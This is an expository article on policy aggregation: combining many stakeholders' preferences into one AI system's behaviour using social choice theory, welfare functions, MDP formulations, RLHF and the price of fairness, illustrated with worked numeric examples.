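# Policy aggregation: combining many stakeholders' objectives into one AI system's behaviour

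## One system, many stakeholders: the problem and its basic concepts

Policy aggregation is the problem of choosing one way of behaving for an AI system that affects many people who want different things from it. For example, a company trains a single chatbot for customers who disagree about politics, manners and risk, and a city runs one set of traffic lights for drivers, cyclists and nearby residents. Whichever policy the system follows, some of these people would have preferred another. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns their preferences into one collective policy. A developer who doesn't deliberately choose a rule still ends up with one, because training has to resolve the disagreements somehow.

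Stakeholders are the people whose preferences are to count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for everyone a system affects, including the general public, and not just those with money at stake. Some stakeholders cannot easily state a preference, such as small children and animals, and might need somebody to speak for them (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). Who counts as a stakeholder, and with what weight, is a political question that somebody has to answer before any aggregation rule can be applied.

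Most of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how individual preferences can combine into collective decisions. The Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the field in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, took it up late. In their early work, they mostly assumed that the machine had to learn the wishes of a single teacher.

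### The formal problem

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) models the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance that taking an action in a state leads to each possible next state. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. All stakeholders share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, but each stakeholder i has their own reward function Rᵢ.

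A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and stochastic otherwise. Stakeholder i's return from π, written Jᵢ(π), is the average reward per step that i can expect if the system follows π indefinitely. A discounted version gives later rewards less weight. Stakeholder i prefers one policy to another exactly when its return is higher. The task is to choose a single π given R₁, …, Rₙ. In a simple model of a chatbot, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

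This set-up makes two assumptions. The first is that all stakeholders share the same account of what each action leads to, since the transitions are common to everyone. The second is that their objectives really do differ. Alamdari and colleagues contrast their model with a related one in which every reward function is a noisy copy of one true reward function, so disagreement is error to be averaged away. That approach may suit a question about arithmetic, but it is much less suited to one about euthanasia.

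The smallest useful example has three stakeholders and a shared assistant that could act in three ways, A, B or C. The numbers are returns.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Chloe | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The assistant may also randomise, in which case each person's return is the expected value. A fair coin toss between A and C gives Ana 7, Ben 6 and Chloe 4.

Ana and Ben like A best and C least, and Chloe has the opposite order. A minimal requirement for a collective choice is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy makes someone better off and no one worse off. A and C are both Pareto optimal, because any change from A makes Ana worse off and any change from C makes Chloe worse off. B is nobody's favourite, so we have to compare it with lotteries between A and C. Such a lottery gives Ben at least the 7 he gets from B only if the probability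 of A is at least three quarters, and it gives Chloe at least the 3 she gets from B only if that probability is at most five eighths. No lottery meets both conditions, so B is Pareto optimal too.

In fact, every lottery over the three options is Pareto optimal. If we multiply Ana's return by 2 and Ben's and Chloe's by 3 each, the sum is 44 for A, B and C, and therefore for any lottery over them. A change that helped one person and hurt nobody would raise the sum above 44, which is impossible. Pareto optimality therefore rules out no policy in this example, and the choice depends entirely on the aggregation rule.

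### Welfare functions and the missing common scale

One family of rules uses a welfare function, which turns the list of returns into a single number, and picks the policy that makes that number largest. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the returns, and Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for it. Egalitarian welfare is the smallest return, so only the worst-off person matters. Nash welfare is the product of the returns (assuming none is negative), which rewards a high total but is close to zero if anyone's return is.

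All three need different people's numbers to be comparable in some way, and behaviour does not show how they compare. Suppose we double Chloe's numbers and add 5, so that A, B and C are worth 5, 11 and 21 to her instead of 0, 3 and 8. She still picks C, and she makes the same choices between lotteries. For example, if she can have either B for certain or a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise, she takes B when 3 > 8p on the old numbers and when 11 > 5 + 16p on the new ones. Both conditions reduce to p < 3/8. An observer could not learn from any choice Chloe might make which set of numbers is right.

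The same holds in any MDP. Replacing Rᵢ with aRᵢ + b, where a is positive, changes the average return of every policy from Jᵢ to aJᵢ + b. The ranking of the policies, and therefore the best policy, stays the same. This change is called a positive affine transformation.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, therefore cannot recover the scale, and scale is not the only ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of evidence the same. One of them, potential shaping, gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Along any path the added terms cancel except for the first, so every policy's discounted return shifts by the same amount.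 A 1999 proof, cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), established that the optimal policies do not change.

The sum, by contrast, depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Suppose option X gives one person 3 and a second person nothing, while Y gives the first nothing and the second 2. The sum is higher for X, but doubling the second person's rewards makes it higher for Y, by 4 to 3, though neither person's preferences have changed. This is Alamdari and colleagues' main objection to adding up reward functions. The minimum is also sensitive to how rewards are expressed, since adding a large constant to one person's rewards can make somebody else the worst off under every policy. Multiplying one person's rewards by a positive number changes the product by the same factor for every policy, so the ranking stays the same, but adding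 a constant can still reorder the policies.

An obvious repair is to rescale everyone's scores so that their worst possible policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. This gives a definite answer, but only by stipulating how different people's scores compare. Ben's returns span 4 points and Chloe's span 8, so after rescaling, one of Ben's original points counts for twice as much as one of hers. That may be right if Ben simply uses a narrower range of numbers, but he may just care less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that rescaling treats a modest person on a cheap diet as exactly as well off as a person whom only caviar satisfies, once each has what they want. Comparisons are less troublesome if welfare means something outside people's minds, such as resources or basic goods, but then somebody has to choose the measure, and the stakeholders may not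 agree on that either.

### Rankings and majority cycles

The other tradition discards the numbers and keeps only each person's order of preference. Ana and Ben both rank the options A-B-C, and Chloe ranks them C-B-A. Stretching or shifting anyone's numbers doesn't change these rankings, but the rankings leave out meaningful information. Moving from A to B takes Ana half of the way from her best option to her worst and takes Ben only a quarter of the way, yet their rankings are identical.

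The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, and adds the points over all voters. Condorcet preferred to compare options two at a time by majority vote, but found that the results can form a cycle, now called a Condorcet cycle. If three people hold the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each person's ranking is consistent. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

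Conitzer and colleagues show with an example how much the outcome can depend on the voting rule. Of 23 voters, four rank the options A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A.

- The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and passes those ballots on to the voters' next choices. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
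- Ranked pairs starts from the majority contests, which here form a cycle, and drops the narrowest of them. That is A's 12 to 11 win over B. What remains is B over C over A, so B wins.

These are the same ballots each time, and three respectable methods elect three different options.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether a better method could avoid all such trouble. He listed conditions that a method for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking might reasonably be expected to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states them as five conditions.

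- **Unrestricted domain.** The method gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings, ties included.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x strictly above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
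- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no single person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

The theorem: for a finite group of people and more than two options, no method satisfies all five.

Majority voting on pairs meets every condition except social ordering. The Borda count breaks independence. Suppose one person ranks four options A-B-C-D and two others rank them B-A-C-D. B gets 8 points and A gets 7. If the first person moves B to the bottom, B drops to 6 and A wins, even though nobody has changed their ranking of A against B.

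How bad this is depends on how much independence matters, and independence is the condition with the weakest defence. It requires the collective ranking of two options to ignore preferences about all other options, even those that are available and relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, for instance, the collective ranking of Bush and Gore would have to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson that anyone who works with rankings alone, and wants neither dictators nor people with vetoes, has to weaken independence. An AI system needs only a winner, not a full ranking, but that doesn't help much because a similar theorem covers rules that pick winners.

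There are three usual ways round the theorem that do not simply give up independence.

The most natural way around the impossibility is to use **intensities**, by letting people report how much they prefer one option to another. But the economist Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains even when each person supplies a full numerical utility function, if nobody can compare one person's scale with another's. Comparing levels ("Chloe is worse off under A than Ben is under C") makes the egalitarian rule available, and comparing gains and losses makes the utilitarian sum available. People's behaviour doesn't settle these comparisons, though, so the exchange rate between their scales has to come from somewhere else. Grades such as "good" or "poor" are a partial substitute. Ranking options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but it works only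 if "good" means much the same to everybody. When people may have very different thresholds, a closely related impossibility applies.

**Restricted preferences** offer another way. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, majority voting never cycles and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Tax rates are the textbook example. Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences are also single-peaked, with the options in the order A, B, C, so no cycle can arise among the three. Single-peaked preferences are less plausible for replies to an open question, which can differ in tone, length, politics and caution at the same time. Discussion may make preferences more single-peaked. Experiments with deliberative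 polls, which record participants' preferences before and after debate, are consistent with the idea that debate leads people to arrange the options along the same line, though the evidence is still thin.

The remaining way is **randomisation**. In the three-person cycle above, every single winner has a majority against it, but a lottery that gives each option a one-third chance does not. Compared with A, for example, the lottery is as likely to draw C, which beats A, as B, which loses to A by the same margin. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version, the maximal lottery, which is a probability mix of options that no other mix beats in expected majority margin. Language models already sample their responses, so a lottery is less strange for them than for a parliament. Conitzer and colleagues also see a fairness argument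 for randomising, since any one answer to a controversial question leaves out something that matters to one side. The drawback is that the outcome for each person can be far from the average. A coin toss between A and C gives Chloe 4 on average but either 0 or 8 on any one toss, which matters a great deal if the assistant acts only once.

### Where the combining happens

The best-known method for fitting a language model to people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score r, to predict these choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). This probability is one half when the scores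 are equal and approaches 1 as y's score rises above that of y′. Finally, developers train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to keep the model from reaching high scores through responses very unlike those it originally produced.

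Learning from one annotator's comparisons is a way to find out what that person wants. When thousands of annotators disagree, the same method also aggregates their preferences, using a rule that nobody wrote down. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. It aggregates their preferences by pooling their comparisons, which is only one of four points where aggregation could happen.

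A designer can estimate a separate reward function for each stakeholder, combine the functions with a welfare function, and train one policy on the result. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which the designer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, runs it for a representative sample of the population, and merges the predicted ratings with an explicit formula. Combining rewards keeps the most information, but it is directly subject to the problem of scale.

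A designer can combine people's comparisons of responses before any individual reward function exists. RLHF does this by default. Conitzer and colleagues propose a more deliberate version, in which a jury ranks the candidate responses to each prompt, a chosen voting rule combines the jurors' rankings into one, and only that combined ranking is used in training. In both procedures, people affect the outcome only by judging the pairs or lists of responses that someone chose to show them.

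*Finished policies.* Stakeholders can also judge complete ways of behaving. In principle, each could rank every deterministic policy and the group could hold an ordinary vote. But an MDP with just 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion such policies, so Alamdari and colleagues work with volumes in the occupancy polytope, the space of long-run behaviour, instead of listing policies. It takes less computation to train one policy per person and switch between them at random. But in the example, the best policies for Ana, Ben and Chloe are A, A and C, so a system that did this would never do B, the only option that nobody ranks last.

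*Written principles.* In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to criticise, revise and compare responses. People still have to agree on the list, and the principles then conflict over particular responses. To handle these conflicts, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats each principle as a voter. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it should get the higher reward, which is the Pareto condition with principles in place of people.

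Agreeing on a list of principles raises a problem that choosing among responses does not, because principles are logically connected. The same problem arises in court when three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract, which requires both that he had a duty not to do something and that he did it. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the duty, and the third accepts only the act. A majority therefore accepts each claim, but a majority also finds him not liable. Similarly, a group that votes on a constitution clause by clause can adopt a document that contradicts itself, even if each member's views are consistent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats a constitution as an object of social choice in its own right, for which someone must still decide whose principles to include and which principle takes priority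 when two conflict.

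## Maximising a welfare function of everyone's returns

The most direct way to choose a policy is to maximise a welfare function of the stakeholders' returns. This requires every stakeholder's reward function and a way to compare one person's returns with another's. The advantage is that anyone can calculate from the formula how large a gain to Chloe would outweigh a given loss to Ana.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

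The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued for adding people's utilities together. His aggregation theorem is about lotteries over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives it three premises:

- Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so there are utility numbers whose expected value reproduces the ranking.
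- The collective ranking of lotteries obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is collectively at least as good, and if it is also better for someone, it is collectively better. This is the Pareto condition applied before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

The collective ranking therefore maximises the expected value of a positively weighted sum of individual utilities. Each lottery has fixed probabilities, so the theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Stakeholders who disagree about the facts need separate treatment.

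Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann wants an apple and Bob wants a strawberry. In one lottery, there is an equal chance that both or neither get their fruit. In another, there is an equal chance that only Ann or only Bob does. Each person has a one-half chance in either lottery, so the Pareto condition makes the two lotteries equally good. If "neither" has collective utility 0, the expected utilities match only if U(both) = U(only Ann) + U(only Bob). When Bob's outcome is fixed, the Pareto condition also makes the collective ranking follow Ann's own, so U(only Ann) is a positive multiple of her utility. The same holds for Bob, so collective utility is a weighted sum of their individual utilities.

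The proof also shows that an opponent can object to the Pareto condition for lotteries. Ann and Bob always end up equal in the first lottery and never in the second, so people who value equality for its own sake will prefer the first. Greaves accepts that they have a principled reason to reject the condition.

The theorem does not specify the weights. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out how they depend on the Pareto condition. If that condition requires only that the group be indifferent whenever every member is, some weights may be negative. The strong version above makes them all positive. The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for every person there are two lotteries between which only that person has a preference. They still need not be equal. In the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, the theorem by itself rules out none of the three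 options, because equal weights select A, weights of 1, 1 and 2 select C, and weights of 5, 15 and 11 select B, which scores 173 against 170 for A and 168 for C.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. But that principle makes sense only if we can compare levels of well-being between people, and we can't infer those comparisons from people's choices.

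Scholars also disagree about whether the theorem's sum measures total well-being. Its utilities describe choices under risk and may not be proportional to well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units each have a higher total utility (4.5) than one with 10 and one with 0 (3.2), though total well-being is 10 in both cases. Amartya Sen and John Weymark concluded that Harsanyi had not justified utilitarianism. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so the disagreement is largely about words.

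In an MDP, stakeholders rank policies by expected return, so their returns are already the kind of utilities Harsanyi's theorem requires, whereas numbers from ratings or comparisons may not be. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites the theorem to justify training language models on the sum of users' utilities, but acknowledges in a footnote that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, not for lotteries.

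### From the sum to the minimum

The sum takes no notice of how the total is divided. As Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, it ranks 101 for one person and 0 for another above 50 for each. The generalised p-mean turns concern for the worse-off into a dial:

Mₚ(J₁, …, Jₙ) = ((J₁ᵖ + … + Jₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

The p-mean requires all returns to be positive, or at least not negative. At p = 1 it is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them as Nash welfare does, and as p goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum.

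*Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018) lists the conditions that together define this family. Welfare rises when one person's utility rises and nobody else's changes. The function is continuous and treats everyone alike. Multiplying everybody's utility by the same factor does not change how policies rank, and people who are equally well off under two policies do not affect the choice between them. A further condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) uses it to limit p to at most 1.

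The generalised Gini function drops the last of the five conditions. It sorts the returns from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest return gives the minimum. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, B scores 5, C scores 4.7 and A scores 4.3.

Here are the three standard welfare functions for Ana, Ben and Chloe, first with the original returns and then with Chloe's doubled.

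| | Sum | Product | Minimum | Sum, Chloe doubled | Product, Chloe doubled | Minimum, Chloe doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **18** | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 17 | **147** | 3 | 20 | **294** | **6** |
| C | 16 | 128 | **4** | **24** | 256 | 4 |

Maximising the sum gives A, maximising the product gives B, and maximising the minimum gives C. If Chloe's numbers are doubled, the sum gives C and the minimum gives B, while the product still gives B. With the original numbers, maximising the p-mean gives A when p is above about 0.86, C when p is below about −1.2, and B in between.

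### Finding the best policy in an MDP

Checking three options by hand is easy, but an MDP has infinitely many stochastic policies. The calculation becomes manageable if we describe a policy by its long-run frequencies. Let d(s, a) be the fraction of steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. Stakeholder i's return is then the sum of d(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in d. The possible frequencies form the occupancy polytope. They are non-negative, they add up to one, and for every state s′ they satisfy

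Σₐ d(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ d(s, a)P(s′ | s, a),

which means that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. To recover the policy, divide d(s, a) by the total frequency of state s.

To maximise the **sum** of everyone's returns, we can add up the reward functions and run ordinary reinforcement learning on R₁ + … + Rₙ. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this method isn't available for fairer objectives, so it works with occupancy measures.

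The **minimum** return can be maximised by maximising an extra variable t, subject to Jᵢ ≥ t for every stakeholder. The objective and constraints are all linear, so standard linear programming solves the problem. Guaranteeing a floor under each person's return adds one more linear constraint per person, though it can reduce total welfare.

Maximising **Nash welfare**, the product of the returns, is equivalent to maximising log J₁ + … + log Jₙ. This sum is a concave function of d, so any local maximum is a global one. *FairDICE* (2025) points out that this problem extends the Eisenberg–Gale programme, a classical model of market equilibrium, from a single allocation to a sequence of decisions.

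All three problems grow with the number of states and actions. A language model has so many possible prompts and responses that training can only solve these problems approximately.

The example has one state, so d is a lottery over A, B and C. Maximising the sum still gives A with certainty, because the objective is linear and no lottery can score higher than its best option. Maximising the minimum gives B and C with equal probability, and all three people have an expected return of 5.5. Maximising Nash welfare gives A about 40% of the time and C about 60%, for expected returns of 6.4, 5.6 and 4.8. Doubling Chloe's returns raises the probability of B under the minimum from 50% to 92%, but does not change the Nash lottery.

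The Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum of returns in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their return under that solution. Someone with half another person's return therefore gets twice the weight. The weights depend on the solution, so a designer can't fix them in advance and run ordinary reinforcement learning.

Fairness and a high total return do not always conflict. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies systems such as a taxi platform with many drivers. If the drivers are interchangeable in their rewards and in how they move between states, a policy that ignores their identities gives them all the same expected return. For a broad class of fair welfare functions, including Gini and the minimum, it is enough to find the policy of this kind with the highest average return, so the choice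 of welfare function starts to matter only when stakeholders differ.

### Averaging before or after

The calculations above take each person's expected return, then apply the welfare function. A designer could instead apply the welfare function to the returns people receive in each run, then average the results. The order makes no difference for the sum, but it can change which policy is chosen under other welfare functions.

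Suppose a coin toss gives two people either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, while a safe action gives them 4 each. Both people expect 5 from the toss, so the Nash welfare of expected returns is 25, against 16 for the safe action. But the product is 9 however the coin lands, so expected Nash welfare is higher for the safe action, at 16 against 9. These scores match an example in *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026). In the case of Ana, Ben and Chloe, randomising no longer helps if Nash welfare is calculated for each outcome and then averaged. A lottery's score is then an average of 0, 147 and 128, so the best choice is B for certain.

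*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging returns before applying the welfare function when the same people use a policy many times and their returns add up, because good and bad draws even out. If the policy runs only once, people get a single draw, and averaging after applying the welfare function makes more sense. An assistant that answers thousands of questions for the same users is closer to the first case.

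Each order gives up one of Harsanyi's premises. Averaging first violates expected utility, because it scores the toss at 25 even though both possible outcomes score 9. Averaging last satisfies expected utility but picks the safe action even though both people would do better, on average, from the toss. Defenders of averaging first can argue that a fair lottery has a value that neither of its outcomes has, which is a long-standing objection to requiring the collective ranking to satisfy expected utility.

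Averaging last is also much harder to compute. The best next action can depend on what each person has already received, so the policy must keep track of this. If Ana has done well so far, for example, the next benefit may do more good if it goes to Chloe. Fan, Tian and Peng (2022) proved in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable in MDPs small enough to write out as a table. They propose a learning algorithm whose actions vary over time, which outperformed methods based on weighted sums in their experiments.

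### A short list of policies instead of one value of p

Calculation can't settle how much priority the worse-off should get. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, therefore look for a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every p up to 1. A policy is nearly optimal if it reaches at least a fraction α of the best possible p-mean. Among the pure options in the example, a portfolio of C alone achieves α = 0.89, and adding B raises this to 0.94.

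The method starts from p₀ = −ln n/ln(1/α), where n is the number of stakeholders. At or below this value, the p-mean and the minimum are within a factor α of each other, so one policy is good enough for the whole range. With 12 stakeholders and α = 0.9, p₀ is about −24. The method then searches for a higher p up to which the current policy is still good enough, trains a new policy at that p, and repeats until p reaches 1. It can check each interval with a single comparison because the p-mean never falls as p rises. If a policy's score at the lower end is at least α times the best score at the upper end, the policy is good enough throughout the interval.

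The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ/ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This bound doesn't depend on the number of stakeholders or the size of the MDP. It requires all rewards to be strictly positive, so it would not apply with Chloe's 0.

One of the three tests used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation whose health workers telephone a limited number of mothers each week. A single policy reached 92% of the best welfare at its worst value of p, a set of two reached 98%, and a set of seven reached essentially 100%. A set of seven trained for randomly chosen values of p reached 95%. In a simulation of disaster relief, one policy reached only 71%, but a set of four reached 99.8%. In a taxi simulation, a set of eight reached 87% against a target of 90%, probably because reinforcement learning does not find exact optima. All these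 percentages are relative to the best of a finite set of trained policies, not the best possible policy.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. The seven-policy portfolio needed 69 rounds of optimisation, though a simpler heuristic reached 99% with seven rounds. *Projection Optimization* (2025) aims to reduce training for language models by combining policies that developers have already trained on single objectives. Somebody must still choose a policy from the portfolio, and policies with similar welfare scores can treat particular groups very differently. The three policies that Kim, Moondra and colleagues illustrate for the telephone programme favour different age and education groups.

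### When the returns have to be learned

So far we have assumed that the reward functions are known. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, instead estimate them from comparisons of responses, each labelled with the party (a person or a group) that made the comparison. They assume that each party's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that its reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. The parties' weights differ but lie in a common space of only r dimensions, so one party's data can help to estimate another's reward.

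The algorithm fits all the reward functions together and draws a confidence set around each. It then scores every policy by the lowest welfare consistent with those sets, and picks the policy with the highest score. This pessimism stops it from choosing a policy that looks good only because the data say little about it. With M parties and n comparisons from each, the welfare lost relative to the best policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

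C*√((r² + dr² log d/M + log(M/δ))/n).

C* is smaller when the comparisons better cover the responses that the best policy would give. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound. The bound is the same for the sum, the minimum and Nash welfare, so in this model one can choose among them on ethical grounds without considering which is easier to learn.

The Nash policy is also approximately Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy can raise one party's return by more than a small fraction without lowering another's. That fraction can grow in proportion to the number of parties, M, so the guarantee is weak when M is large. Both results cover only deterministic policies and assume honest feedback. In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, the method lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately or pooling everyone's comparisons, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000.

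Learning rewards from comparisons doesn't solve the problem of scale, because the Bradley-Terry model derives reward differences from choice frequencies and so treats consistency as strength of feeling. A party that prefers one response 90% of the time gets a reward gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, while one that prefers it 60% of the time gets a gap of about 0.4. A party whose members answer carelessly, or disagree among themselves, will have smaller rewards and less influence on the sum.

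No amount of data can determine the zero point of the returns. Zhong and colleagues add a constant C₀ to every reward to keep the returns positive, but it cancels out of all comparisons, and they acknowledge that different values can lead to different policies. In the example, adding 20 to everyone's returns gives products of 16,800 for A, 16,767 for B and 16,128 for C, so Nash welfare now picks A, as the sum does. In general, when the constant is large, everyone's return is large compared with the differences between policies, and the product ranks policies almost as the sum does. A designer who adds a large constant to be safe therefore also reduces the protection that Nash welfare gives to the worse-off.

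### Rescaling everyone to the range 0 to 1

The usual response to both problems is the 0-to-1 rescaling introduced earlier. B is then worth 0.5 to Ana, 0.75 to Ben and 0.375 to Chloe. The sums are 2 for A, 1.625 for B and 1 for C, so A wins, and doubling Chloe's original returns no longer changes the result. Maximising Nash welfare on the rescaled returns means playing A two thirds of the time instead of 40%, because rescaling moves the zero point for Ana and Ben.

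Rescaling still treats the gap between best and worst returns as equally important for everyone, even if one person stands to lose thirty seconds at a traffic light and another may be unable to cross the road at all. It also requires solving two reinforcement learning problems for every stakeholder, one for each endpoint.

The endpoints depend on which policies are on the list, too. Suppose the designer adds an option D that gives Ana and Ben −10 each and Chloe 0. D is worse than C for everyone, but adding it stretches Ana's range from 6 points to 20 and Ben's from 4 to 18, so each of their original points counts for less. The rescaled sums become 2 for A, 2.17 for B and 2.48 for C, and the winner changes from A to C. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) derives a rescaled sum from axioms. One of them, independence of redundant acts, limits such effects, but it protects the ranking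 only from options that are redundant given the others. D is not redundant, since no mixture of A, B and C is that bad for Ana or Ben, so the axiom doesn't rule out the change in winner.

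## What protecting the worst-off costs in total welfare

In the example, policy A has the highest total, 18, but gives Chloe nothing. Every other policy has a lower total, so any rule that gives her more also reduces the total. How much it falls depends on the rule and on which other policies are available.

### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the share of total welfare that a fair rule gives up:

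(highest possible total − total under the fair rule) / highest possible total.

In the example, the lottery that maximises Nash welfare has a total welfare of about 16.8, which is 6.7% below the highest possible total. Maximising the minimum welfare gives each of the three people 5.5, for a total of 16.5, or 8.3% below the highest possible.

The paper bounds the fraction of the maximum total welfare that is lost under two rules. Proportional fairness, the operations research term for maximising Nash welfare, loses at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for n people. Max-min fairness expresses each person's return as a fraction of the most that person could get, then raises the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It loses at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

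| People | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Suppose a communication network has three links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Three clients need one link each, and two clients need all three. If the short routes get all the capacity, the network delivers 3 units. Max-min fairness gives each of the five clients a third of a unit, for a total of 1.67 units and a loss of 44.4%, which equals the bound. Proportional fairness gives clients on short routes 0.6 units each and clients on long routes 0.2 each, for a loss of 27%. Fairness lowers the total here because each unit sent over a long route uses capacity that could have carried three units for other clients.

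The bounds hold under two conditions. The first is that the achievable combinations of returns form a closed, bounded and convex set. Convexity means that any average of two achievable combinations is also achievable. Without convexity, a fair rule can lose almost 100% of total welfare, even with only two people. Suppose a planner can either give everything to one person, who then gets 1, or split it so that each person gets only 0.01. A fair rule without lotteries picks the split and loses 98% of the total. With lotteries the set is convex, and a coin toss for the whole prize gives each person 0.5 on average without reducing the total. MDPs meet this condition as long as stochastic policies are allowed.

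The second condition is that everyone has the same maximum return. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, point out that we can rescale people's returns to meet it when the numbers only represent preferences, but not when they measure something like years of life or minutes of delay. Unequal maxima increase the worst-case loss, which is greatest when one person could gain vastly more than anyone else. Ana, Ben and Chloe's maxima are 10, 8 and 8, which raises the bounds in the 2011 paper to 32% for proportional fairness and 35% for max-min fairness, though the actual losses are 6.7% and 6.9%. Even with equal maxima, the 2011 bound for proportional fairness is exact only when the number of people is a square number, and Cao and colleagues lower the two-person figure from 8.6% to 6.7%.

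If lotteries are allowed and maximum returns are equal, two people give up at most a ninth of their total welfare under either rule. For a chatbot with millions of users, the bounds allow almost any loss, so a designer would have to measure the loss for that system.

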